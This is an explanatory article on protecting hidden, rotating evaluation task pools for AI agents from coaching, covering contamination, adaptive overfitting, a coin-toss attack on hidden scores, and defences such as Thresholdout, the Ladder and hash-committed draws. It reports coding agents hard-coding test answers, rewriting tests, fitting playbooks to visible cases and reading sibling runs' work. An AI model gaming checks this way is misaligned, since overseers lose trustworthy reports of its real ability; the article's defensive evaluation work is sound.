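# Hidden and rotated evaluation tasks: keeping an in-house test set from being coached by its builders

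## How does an in-house test set come to be coached?

Held-out testing is the standard way to estimate how well a machine-learning system will handle new cases. Developers set some data aside, build the system without it, and then score the finished system on it. Companies now also use this method to test products built around a language model, including agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step jobs. The test data for these products is a set of tasks, each consisting of a test item, its environment, its answer or automatic checker, and its scoring rule.

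Textbooks divide data by use. Developers use training data to adjust the model's internal numbers, and development data, which many books call validation data, to choose between models, prompts and settings. They should use test data only for the final report, and the online textbook from Runestone Academy reserves a separate blind set for it. O'Reilly's *Using a hold-out test set* explains that trying many versions biases the score used to pick the winner, so an unbiased score requires new data.

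A test estimates the expected loss on a random future case, as defined in the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*. Nobody can compute that directly, so the evaluator averages the loss over n test tasks. If a system passes 150 of 200 tasks, the estimated pass rate is 75%, with a standard error of about three points. The average is a fair estimate if the tasks are a random sample of the cases that matter and played no part in building the system. According to LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, that independence is no longer guaranteed if anyone used the test sample in training or in tuning the settings. Adding more tasks reduces the standard error but doesn't restore independence.

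Builders are the people and automated agents who change the system under test, through code, prompts, training data or choice of version. Evaluators write, hold, select and score the test tasks. In a small company, the same people may do both jobs. Large companies try to separate the roles. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety* distinguishes development evaluations, which run throughout training, from assurance evaluations, which a group outside the development team conducts. That group uses strictly managed datasets and passes only high-level insights back to the developers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a similar rule for its red teams, the specialists who look for a model's weaknesses.

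A stricter arrangement hides the tasks from builders, draws a new selection for each evaluation, and moves used tasks into a regression suite, a set of known tasks that builders rerun after each change to check for breakage. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how test sets come to be coached.

### Three forms of coaching

Coaching is any change, deliberate or not, that raises the score on a test more than it raises the ability the test should measure. The principle behind it is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* paraphrases the law to mean that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, takes the law as a caution against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement.

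Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers customers' messages, and tests it on 200 tasks, most of them refund requests.

The most familiar form of coaching is contamination, in which test tasks or their answers reach the training data or the prompt. Suppose one of the 200 tasks has a customer asking for a refund on the last day of a 30-day window. The task and its approved answer end up among the examples for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The assistant then gets the task right but still mishandles a real customer who writes in on day 29.

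Adaptive overfitting can happen even if builders never see the test tasks, because they can learn from the scores alone. Suppose a builder tries twenty versions of a prompt, runs each on the same 200 tasks and ships the one with the highest score. Part of that version's lead is probably luck with those particular tasks, and the luck will not carry over to next month's customers.

In task specialisation, builders coach the assistant on the kind of task they know is in the test, without having seen the tasks themselves. Suppose everyone at the company knows that the test is mostly refund requests, so a builder generates thousands of practice refund chats, trains the assistant on them, and refund scores go up. This is ordinary training if the company wanted to know how well the assistant handles refunds, but managers who treat the score as a measure of how it handles customers in general are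 now reading too much into it.

The effect can be large. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, took 56 base models (models before any tuning for chat) and two well-known public tests: MMLU, multiple-choice questions on world knowledge, and GSM8K, grade-school maths problems. They split the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about that time begin to mention practices such as mixing instruction data into the first stage of training. Then they fitted

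A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C the computation spent on training, c the point at which scores start to rise above chance, r the score from guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. So θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Next they gave every model, old and new, the same extra training on material of the tested kind: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or about 600,000 maths problems. The advantage fell to half a point on both tests, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also produced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning a group of older models on that material, after which the models scored 8.6 and 22.3 points higher than their untouched copies.

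One further check counts against memorised test questions as the explanation for the original gap. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format, where the evaluator looks at which completion the model gives the highest probability. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, a large advantage appeared, so the newer models had apparently got better at the multiple-choice format.

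The date is only a proxy for what each developer did, since most training data is secret, and the causal interpretation rests on assumptions. Still, the experiment on the older models makes that interpretation hard to dismiss. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the practice "not a malpractice" and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Keeping individual tasks secret does little to protect an organisation's test set from it, because builders need to know only what kind of task is coming. The proposed remedy is to give every model equal fine-tuning before a comparison, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concede that this takes a significant amount of fine-tuning, and that for many tasks suitable training data may be expensive or unavailable.

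### The ordinary routes

In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They also warn that working for a long time to improve on one benchmark favours techniques that happen to suit it.

Coaching can easily start in a company's bug tracker. After an evaluation run, an engineer pastes a failed task into a ticket, with the customer's message, the wrong reply, and the reply that would have passed. Weeks later, a colleague looking for realistic training examples finds the tracker's hard cases, with correct answers attached, and exports them into the fine-tuning data, perhaps without knowing that they began as test tasks. *When Your Test Set Leaks Into Fine-Tuning*, a practitioner's post, explains that this route is so damaging because the tasks that fail are the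 ones that best separate a good version from a mediocre one, so the test loses its most informative items first. The post also describes a less visible route, in which a team asks a model for variations on its test prompts and trains on the output. Because the output paraphrases the test, a search for shared runs of words will not find it.

Some methods deliberately reveal hidden tests to the builder. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a way to build agents from written specifications while hiding 30 to 60% of the tests from the automated builder. In benchmark mode, the hidden tests stay frozen throughout a trial. In production mode, hidden tests that the agent fails become visible, and the builder tries again. This is sensible for a company that wants its known failures fixed, but once every failed test has been revealed, the only tests still hidden are those the agent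 has just passed. The pass rate on hidden tests therefore starts at 100% unless someone writes new ones.

A test bank can also leak into the prompt. Language models often do better when the prompt includes a few worked examples, and many products automatically fetch stored examples that resemble the user's question. *The Eval Set That Started Leaking Into Your Prompt* tells the story of a team whose only labelled examples were its test tasks, so an engineer pointed the retrieval system at the test file. The prompt for each test question could then include very similar questions with their answers. Every improvement in retrieval raised the score, but users noticed no improvement in the product.

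Choosing a version because it scored best on the test set is also coaching, though it looks the most innocent because development data is meant to be used that way. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026), an essay about software that recognises songs in live recordings, describes a developer who sees from the held-out results that the software often confuses two songs, adds a rhythm feature, moves a threshold and runs the held-out set again. The test labels have then changed the system, even though none of them entered training. Stopping work once the score looks acceptable has the same effect. The essay defines a holdout as "a promise about unavailable information", and by that definition tuning a threshold on test results breaks the promise just as copying an answer does.

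The same project had earlier split its data so that some performances appeared on both sides. A check for duplicate rows would have missed this, because each row held a pair of performances and no pair was repeated across the split. The company with the refund assistant would make the same mistake if it split its data by message, because messages from one customer's complaint could then fall on both sides.

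### When the builder is a coding agent

People leak tests by forgetting, reusing and choosing. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself, can do all of this faster. If the test tasks are in the repository, where the project's shared code is stored, the agent can read them while it works. If it is told to raise a score, it can change something, rerun the test and repeat until the budget runs out.

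*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a real product, an app that checks recitation of the Quran from memory. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had to write programs that identified the recited verses from a rough speech transcript. Each agent got three runs, starting from the same blank file and using the same 258 labelled recordings. Codex's average error was 0.007 and Claude Code's was 0.078. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, largely memorised answers to individual test rows, while Claude Code's contained none. The loophole in the test harness was accidental.

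For a second study, the team added a held-out set and told both agents about it, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, and isolated the runs from one another. Isolation was needed because agents had read a sibling run's work through the shared version history and left notes for "future runs" in persistent memory. The memorising stopped, but the study made too many changes at once, with only three runs per agent, to show which were responsible. Memorising did not go with poor engineering. On held-out recordings, Codex's code had the lower error at finding verses and splitting the transcript (0.085 against 0.121), though it failed to reject one recording that was not recitation.

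*AgentSWE* (2026) reports the same habit on a larger scale, in coding agents that built or improved other agents. In 14 of 25 optimisation runs, the builders fitted their work to the visible cases. In two of those runs, they sorted tasks by keyword and attached a playbook for each visible category. Scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on development cases but fell by about 15 points on held-out ones. Eleven runs that built an agent from scratch scored 90 or more at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on held-out cases.

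That last gap is probably not all coaching. The researchers traced held-out executions of agents built from scratch, and 58% failed a basic validity check, nearly all because they crashed or ran out of time. *OWE-Bench* (2026) cautions that a raw gap between development and hidden scores is not evidence of overfitting, because the hidden cases may be harder or the scoring may differ. As a control, it measures the gap for a fixed reference design on the same split. On a structural-engineering task, the agents' gap exceeded the reference's by 0.107 on the reward scale, and about half of that excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

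Old tests can also leak information about hidden ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents worked through successive change requests on a codebase, and the tests for each new request always stayed hidden. Leaving the tests for earlier requests in the repository raised scores by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with clean runs in both conditions. Some of that gain is legitimate, because old tests help an agent avoid breaking working code, but some comes from leakage, because they also reveal names and conventions that the next hidden tests rely on.

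In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), a co-founder of the access-management software company StrongDM, describes a team there that forbids humans to write or review code. The team's coding agents soon took shortcuts. For example, a function that consists of "return true" passes a narrowly written test but does nothing useful. Adding more kinds of test did not solve this, since an agent can rewrite a test in the codebase to match the code. The team turned to "scenarios", end-to-end stories of a user getting something done, which it often stores outside the codebase, "similar to a 'holdout' set in model training". It estimates what fraction of all observed runs through the scenarios would likely satisfy the user.

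In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who had visited the team the previous October, compares hiding the scenarios from the agents to aggressive testing by an outside quality-assurance team. Stanford Law School is less comfortable, because the judge is also a language model and may share the builder's blind spots. Hiding the scenarios does not help with that, and it works only if access controls keep the agents out.

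McCarthy's account is the company's own description and gives no defect rates. There is no known controlled comparison of StrongDM's scenarios with the same checks kept inside the codebase. Others have so far only proposed tests. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) calls an experiment on the evaluator channel central but lists it as future work. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) hypothesizes that verification an agent cannot reach lowers the rate at which defective work gets through, and proposes to test this by holding the checks fixed and changing only where they run.

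## How can builders overfit to tasks they have never read?

Builders can overfit to hidden tasks as long as evaluators keep reporting scores on them. Tuning a system to those scores is what statisticians call adaptive data analysis, in which each step depends on what earlier steps revealed about the same data. According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), adaptivity is one of the main reasons research findings so often turn out to be false.

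The usual error bars, such as plus or minus three percentage points on a score of 150 out of 200, assume that nobody chose the system by looking at its results on those tasks. Suppose a builder tries twenty prompts on the 200 tasks, each prompt has a true pass rate of 75%, and their results are independent. The best of the twenty will score about 81% on average, six points above its true rate. Real prompts for one assistant mostly pass and fail the same tasks, so this gap is usually smaller.

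Statistics has a cheap remedy if the builder lists every version before seeing any score. As Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out, with k versions fixed in advance and n tasks, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

For 200 tasks and 95% confidence, this formula gives a margin of 9.6 points for one version and 16.3 points for a thousand. The margin for one version is wider than one based on the standard error because the formula holds for any pass rate. The formula assumes that the builder commits to the whole list of versions before seeing any scores, so it no longer applies once version 501 depends on the scores of the first 500.

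### Climbing from coin tosses

An extreme example shows how far off the scores can then be. Suppose the hidden test has n yes/no items, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund. The builder knows nothing about refunds and proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin, and note the k scores.
2. Flip every sheet that scored below half, so that each yes becomes a no and each no a yes. A sheet with 46 right answers out of 100 becomes a sheet with 54.
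3. For each item, give the answer that most of the sheets now give.

Take a single sheet first. The number of right answers has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. On average, it lands about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean (the exact factor is √(2/π)), or 0.4√n items. After flipping, all of these deviations point upwards, so a sheet is right on any given item with probability

p ≈ 1/2 + 0.4/√n

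With 100 items, that is 54%.

Now take one item and count how many of the k sheets get it right. The sheets are independent of each other, so the count has a mean of k/2 + 0.4k/√n and a standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is right if the count exceeds k/2. The mean lies above that line by 0.4k/√n, and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.8√(k/n). The expected accuracy of the majority answer is therefore

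Φ(0.8√(k/n))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

With 100 items and 100 sheets, this comes to Φ(0.8), or about 79%. The builder's true ability is 50% regardless, because the builder is still guessing at random on new items. Picking the best of the 100 sheets would have given about 62 or 63%, so most of the false gain comes from combining them. With 500 items and 50 sheets, the majority answer scores about 60%. With 200 items and 1,000 sheets, it scores about 96%, which is 46 points above the true ability, while the formula for versions fixed in advance allowed an error of 16 points.

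A program can fill in the answer sheets without the builder seeing the items. Each version can run the customer's message through a scrambling formula that turns any text into a yes or a no and always gives the same answer for the same text. A different formula produces a different answer sheet. The final program runs all k formulas, reverses the answers from those that scored below half, and takes a vote. It scores 79% on the hidden test but 50% on everything else, even though the builder has read no tasks and the program stores no answers.

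Blum and Hardt analyse a slightly weaker version of this attack, which discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them, and prove that the false gain is still of the order of √(k/n). In their simulation with 12,000 random labels, the score reported on 4,000 of them climbed steadily, while the final answers did no better than chance on the other 8,000. Only very coarse rounding helps, because the proof holds even for scores accurate only to within 1/√n. For 200 tasks that is seven points, so rounding to the nearest five would not stop the attack.

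An honest analyst can overfit to a holdout set while following what looks like good practice. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. Each case has 10,000 attributes and a label, all random, so no classifier can truly beat 50% accuracy. The analyst finds attributes that correlate with the label in the training data and keeps only those that correlate in the same direction in the holdout. The analyst then combines the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scores over 63% on the same holdout. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, does not solve the problem, because the same data are still used both to choose the attributes and to judge the result.

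### Rationing the feedback

This kind of overfitting depends on how much builders learn from each reported score, so evaluators can protect a test by revealing less. The best-known methods differ in what information they withhold.

Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which shows builders as little as possible of the holdout while their results on it agree with their results on data they already have. It needs a training set, which builders may use as they like, a hidden holdout, a threshold (say four points), a source of random noise, and a budget. For each version a builder submits, the evaluator's software does the following:

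1. It computes the version's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between the two with the threshold, after adding a little noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score. The builder learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
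5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here it keeps each answer from depending much on any single task, which leaves builders little to tune to. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with enough holdout tasks, every answer will be close to the truth with high probability until the budget runs out, even if the builder bases each version on all the earlier answers. The number of versions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number that trip the threshold grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout reported an accuracy within its four-point threshold of the classifier's true accuracy. When the researchers planted a real signal in 20 of the attributes,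 the analyst still found a good classifier.

However, for a tolerance of ten points, a thousand versions, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula in the proof requires about 1.7 million holdout tasks. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used looser settings, but even these suit large datasets. If the training set and the holdout have 200 tasks each and the pass rate is about 75%, the two scores will differ by more than four points about a third of the time by chance alone. A company also tends to tune hard on its development tasks, which serve as the training set here. This creates a real gap between the scores, so nearly every submission uses up a unit of budget.

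Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests like those on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions for hidden labels and see a public ranking while the contest runs. The evaluator chooses a margin and keeps track of the best score reported so far. If a new version beats that score by more than the margin, the evaluator reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin, which becomes the new best score. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old best score, and the builder cannot tell whether the new version was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

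This works because a builder's next submission can depend only on what the evaluator has reported. Most reports under the Ladder repeat the last one, so the entire history can be recorded by listing the rounds in which the best score rose, along with the new scores. With a margin of ten points, there can be at most about ten such rounds. That leaves few enough possible histories to list every version the builder could ever submit, and the formula for versions fixed in advance applies to the whole list. Blum and Hardt show that the error in the reported best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions. With full reporting, an attacker can push the error up to the order of √(k/n), which grows far faster with k.

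The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best version so far, and it too is weak for small tests. With a ten-point margin, the proof requires more than 6,000 tasks to ensure with 95% confidence that the reported best is within 20 points of the truth after a thousand submissions. The Ladder does better in practice than in the worst case. Its scores stayed close to the truth under an adapted version of the coin-toss attack, because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck.

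Blum and Hardt also give a variant that calculates the margin from the results, which is easy to apply in-house. The evaluator compares the new version with the best earlier one task by task and reports the new score only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference. Suppose a new prompt fixes 14 of the 200 tasks and breaks 4. The gain is five points and the standard error is about two, so the builder sees the new score. If the prompt fixes 9 and breaks 7, the gain is only one point and the builder doesn't see the new score. The main drawback for builders is that an engineer who makes several real improvements of half a point each sees no progress until together they exceed the margin. Blum and Hardt describe the one-standard-error rule as mainly heuristic, since it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons.

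A builder can also get around the Ladder by opening several accounts and pooling what each one learns. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. The paper deals with people in contests, but fifty coding agents that share notes and each have their own best score are in the same position as one person with fifty accounts. By that bound, the test set needs fifty times as many tasks as it would for one agent. It is simpler to give all the agents one Ladder, so that an agent sees a new score only if it beats the group's best score.

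Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, go further and release no scores at all. The builder explores other data freely, proposes a version together with a test it should pass, and learns only whether it passed on the holdout. The process stops after a set number of passes, k, or a set number of attempts, s. If each single test has probability p of wrongly passing a bad version, the probability that any bad version gets through is at most

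s^k · p

Builders learn so little from a "no" that they could have planned their next attempt without it. A builder could assume that every version will fail and list in advance what to try after each failure. As long as every answer is "no", the actual attempts will match that list, so the evaluator can treat them as though the builder had fixed them beforehand. The builder departs from the list only after a "yes", which is why the number of passes appears as an exponent.

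Suppose the company wants to release the assistant only if its true pass rate is above 80%, and accepts a 5% risk of being wrong. With 200 tasks and one attempt, the assistant has to score about 85%. If builders may make a hundred attempts and stop at the first pass, the risk accepted on each attempt has to be a hundred times smaller, which raises the required score to about 89%. For ten thousand attempts, it rises to only about 92%. Permitting a second pass raises the required score much more than permitting additional failures does, since a hundred attempts with two passes already require about 92%.

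The drawbacks for builders are that they never learn how close they came to passing and that the high bar rejects real improvements. A version that truly passes 85% of cases would clear the 89% bar only about one time in twenty. After the last permitted pass, the evaluator needs a new holdout. Anyone who wants to publish a score also needs another hidden set, because this one gives only a yes-or-no answer. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that the scheme can be reversed for a builder whose proposals nearly always pass, so that the holdout lasts until a set number of proposals have failed. This would suit a company that ships small updates every week and only wants to stop the occasional bad one.

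For a company with a few hundred tasks, the yes-or-no scheme is probably the most useful of these, because its guarantee is still meaningful at that size. The company can use it to decide whether to release, and builders can get detailed feedback from development tasks that aren't used for the final figure.

### Ten thousand scores on a hundred tasks

The organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle contest have warned that entrants could overfit to its private test set without reading it. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of small grids and applies it to a new grid. The private set had 100 puzzles. In 2024, entrants' programs ran on a machine with no internet access, so entrants were meant to learn only their scores.

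*ARC Prize 2024*, a report on that year's contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), says that the 100 hidden puzzles had not changed since 2019 and that all four ARC-AGI contests had used them for interim rankings. By then, participants had received "on the order of 10,000" scores from the set. The report calls this a significant risk of overfitting, since each score can reveal a tiny amount of information about the puzzles. The 10,000 figure is rough, and the report also counts 17,789 entries in the 2024 contest alone.

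Chollet and colleagues describe overfitting as a risk but do not measure it. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024, which they credit to new methods. The coin-toss attack would not work well on these puzzles, because a random grid is almost never right and an entrant learns very little from a row of zeros. Even so, a hundred scores per puzzle is far too many for a set that is supposed to give an independent result.

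Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) repeat this warning in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, while planning a contest of their own. They call a test case that an independent party holds and never discloses a "golden sample", and they argue that returning even a score after each submission reduces its value. They also quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a medical imaging contest, who counted only each team's latest entry but later found identical scores across many test cases, suggesting that the same groups had entered under several accounts.

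To remedy this, the 2024 report proposed using one hidden set for interim scores and another for the final result, and the organisers did so in the next edition of the test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private puzzles for rankings during a contest and 120 private ones for final scoring. Entrants can still overfit to the first set, but that no longer distorts the final result. The second set reveals information only through final scores, although this information would also accumulate if the same puzzles were used for many years.

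### Why the contests look clean

Researchers who looked for this kind of overfitting found surprisingly little, given how much theory predicts it. The best-known check used ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs that researchers had competed on for most of a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and rescored existing models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. But gains on the old test corresponded to even larger gains on the new one, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made the later gains shrink. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell probably because the new photographs were slightly harder.

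Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. A reconstruction of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, gave the same result. Blum and Hardt had earlier rerun a single Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own method because there was hardly any overfitting to prevent.

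Blum and Hardt suggest as an explanation that people may in effect run the Ladder on themselves, by using the hidden test only to check whether their latest version is well ahead of their previous best and ignoring small differences. Similarity between entries probably helps too. In the photo contest, the best submissions failed on roughly the same cases, so fifty of them gave far fewer than fifty independent chances to score well by luck. A larger test also helps. ImageNet scores usually come from 50,000 photographs. On a yes/no test of that length, 200 coin-toss sheets would raise the score from 50% to only about 52%, compared with 79% on a test of 200 items.

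Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the papers on the Ladder and Thresholdout, has since written a book on why benchmarks have worked and what crisis they now face. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt's recipe for a benchmark is to allow anything on the training set and then rank the models on the test set. The replications support using benchmarks for ranking. On the new ImageNet photographs, every score dropped by more than ten points, but the order of the models barely changed. A company can therefore have some confidence in using its hidden tasks to choose between two prompts, but much less in using them to promise a client that the assistant handles 90% of messages correctly.

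None of these explanations carries over easily to automated builders. The replications cover people, who get tired, face daily submission limits and mostly try changes they have reason to think will work. A coding agent can submit thousands of versions and, unless told otherwise, may keep every change that gains even one task. That is equivalent to the Ladder without the margin that filters out lucky gains. The test is also likely to be small. With 200 yes/no items and 2,000 coin-toss versions, the majority answer would score over 99%.

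An agent that makes small edits to one program should overfit more slowly than one that submits coin tosses, because its versions are nearly as alike as the entries in the photo contest. But it could still write playbooks like those in *AgentSWE* for tasks it has never seen, by guessing at categories, trying a different rule for each, and keeping the rules that raise the score. This is ordinary learning if the categories are large, but it comes close to the scrambling trick if each contains only two or three hidden tasks.

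The replications don't show how much of this happens in practice, since they predate coding agents of this kind. A company could find out fairly easily by letting an agent use reported scores from one hidden set to guide its work, scoring every tenth version on a second set without showing the agent the result, and checking whether the two sets of scores diverge. Access to scores is also easier to limit for agents than for people, because every request goes through software that can count it, refuse it or answer only yes or no.

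## How does a hidden, rotating task pool work?

Rationing feedback makes a fixed test last longer, but every reported score still reveals something about the tasks. Rotation makes that information less useful by changing the tasks. Evaluators build a task pool of hidden tasks and take a new selection from it for each evaluation. "Draw" means both the selection and the function that makes it.

Suppose the company with the refund assistant gives it tools to look up an order, apply the returns policy and pay the refund itself. The evaluators write 500 tasks for this agent and run 50 of them each month. If the agent's true success rate is 40%, it would pass about 200 of the full 500, and on average it passes 20 of each month's 50.

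The published designs closest to this scheme are public benchmarks, on which outside developers compete. Most of their methods also work inside a company.

### One round from start to finish

The first step is to write and check the tasks. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose a recurring exam for language models, modelled on school olympiads in mathematics and computing. They ask each task author for a problem statement, a scoring plan, an explanation of what makes the data fresh, an estimate of running costs, and a note on the mistakes the task should expose. The organisers then search for near-duplicates and check each task for ambiguities and scoring loopholes. For example, if a checker for the refund agent only looks for the words "your refund is on its way", the agent can pass by writing them without issuing the refund.

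Evaluators can save work by starting from cases that somebody has already decided. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) contains 1,670 questions on Thai law built from court rulings. Language models selected suitable rulings and extracted the facts and questions. The approved answers are passages copied word for word from the rulings. Programs checked these passages against the source, and human annotators then reviewed every item. A company could do the same with old complaints that a senior employee settled.

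Next, the evaluators place each task in a stratum, a group of tasks that test the same skill at about the same difficulty. Suppose the company distinguishes five skills (returns, late deliveries, billing errors, account changes and damaged goods) and two levels of difficulty, judged by how often a fixed older version of the agent passes. This gives ten strata of 50 tasks each, and the evaluators draw five tasks from each. Suppose the current agent passes 60% of the easier tasks and 20% of the harder ones. Without strata, a random draw could easily contain 28 harder tasks one month and 22 the next, which would move the expected score by about five points with no change to the agent.

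The builders then hand over the version they want tested, and the evaluators freeze it. They record which model, prompts, code, tools and stored documents it uses, and accept no changes until the round is over. This is difficult if the agent depends on a model that another company hosts, because that company can alter the model without changing its name. Cruz and Aji would report such results separately, as weaker evidence. They also suggest asking a few questions twice to see whether the answers change during the test. A mismatch is only weak evidence that the model was altered, since many models give varying answers to the same question anyway.

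The evaluators draw the tasks only after the freeze, so that a builder who learns the selection can no longer adjust the agent to it. They run the 50 tasks on their own machines, with a mock order database and under rules they fixed in advance. Cruz and Aji would allow one retry, and only after a temporary infrastructure fault. If the organisers find a scoring bug, they must disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry.

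Such rules can greatly affect scores. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ArxivRoll, a benchmark that allowed at most 50 tokens (word fragments) per answer. On questions with four options, Qwen3-14B scored about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 30%. The limit probably cut the larger model off before it gave an answer the scorer could read.

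Versions that are being compared should all be tested on the same draw of tasks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) requires this in its proposed "proctored exams", in which all eligible models take the same undisclosed items at the same time. If the company tests one prompt on March's draw and another on April's, part of the difference in their scores will come from the tasks.

After the run, builders receive a limited result, such as a pass or fail for the whole version. The evaluators keep the agent's transcripts because those contain the tasks.

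Finally, the evaluators decide whether to reuse or retire each of the 50 tasks. They keep a record of each task's exposure, meaning how often and to whom the task or its result has been shown. A task can go back into the pool if no builder has seen it and its result was reported only as part of a total. If someone showed a builder the transcript to explain a failure, the evaluators retire the task, and it can join the regression suite. Testing companies keep similar records for exams taken by people. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard at the language-learning company Duolingo whose measures include the highest exposure of any item and the share of items rarely used.

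### The draw

Any random-number generator could pick 50 tasks, but nobody could check afterwards that the evaluators had run it only once. A keyed pseudorandom function avoids this problem. It takes a secret key and an input and returns a number that looks random to anyone without the key, but the same key and input always give the same number. Most programming languages come with a suitable one, HMAC-SHA256. The draw works as follows:

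1. The evaluators generate a long random key, K, and store it where builders cannot read it.
2. For round r, a program computes a number for every task in the pool:

v = F(K, r, task ID)

3. Within each stratum, the program ranks the tasks by v.
4. It takes the five tasks with the lowest numbers from each stratum, which makes 50.

For example, with numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a harder returns task with the ID R-031 might get 0.04 in round 7. That would very probably put it among the lowest five of the 50 tasks in its stratum. In round 8, the input is different, so the task gets an unrelated number, perhaps 0.77, and stays in the pool.

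Each task has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn each month. Builders who know all the earlier draws still can't predict the next one without the key. The evaluators can add or retire a task without changing any other task's number, so the other tasks in its stratum stay in the same order.

If the evaluators return every task to the pool, about five of each month's 50 will be repeats from the previous month. They can avoid this by skipping recently used tasks when they go down the ranking. If they retire every task after one use, the pool runs out in ten months.

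### Committing to the draw in advance

The evaluators hold the key, so builders and managers have to trust them not to choose a convenient one. The evaluators know from earlier rounds roughly which tasks the agent passes, so one who wanted to please a manager could try many keys and keep the one that selects the most of those tasks. The agent's true pass rate is 40%, but the best of twenty keys would give it a score of about 51%, and the best of a million would give it nearly 70%. A sceptical evaluator could push the score down in the same way.

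The remedy is to publish a hash of the key and the pool before the round. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one, or to work back from the fingerprint to the file. The published string therefore fixes the key and the tasks without revealing them. After the round, an auditor takes the following steps:

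1. The auditor receives the key and the pool from the evaluators, hashes both, and compares the results with the published fingerprints.
2. The auditor reruns the draw for that round.
3. The auditor checks that the 50 tasks it selects are the 50 that the evaluators scored.

If all three checks succeed, nobody swapped a task or a key after publication.

A builder could guess a short or predictable text and check the guess by comparing its hash with the published one, so the evaluators should add a long random string to each file before hashing. Cruz and Aji instead publish a hash of an encrypted archive that includes the scoring code. Including the code matters because someone who can't change the tasks could still make the scoring more lenient. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring companies' AI systems, similarly identifies its evaluator code by a hash of its contents.

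In Cruz and Aji's proposal, a committee selects the tasks by judgement, considering variety and difficulty. The hash would show that the committee did not change the tasks after sealing them, but not why it chose them. A keyed draw explains the choice, because the key and the pool determine which tasks are selected.

The evaluators could still have tried a million keys before publishing the hash. To prevent this, they can add a public number that nobody could have known at the time, such as the result of a national lottery held after the freeze. The formula becomes

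v = F(K, r, L, task ID)

where L is the lottery result. The evaluators can't choose L, and builders can't do anything with it because they lack K.

The auditor also needs a log of every run. An agent that passes a task on one attempt may fail it on the next, so evaluators could run the same 50 tasks five times and report only the best score, and the hashes would still match.

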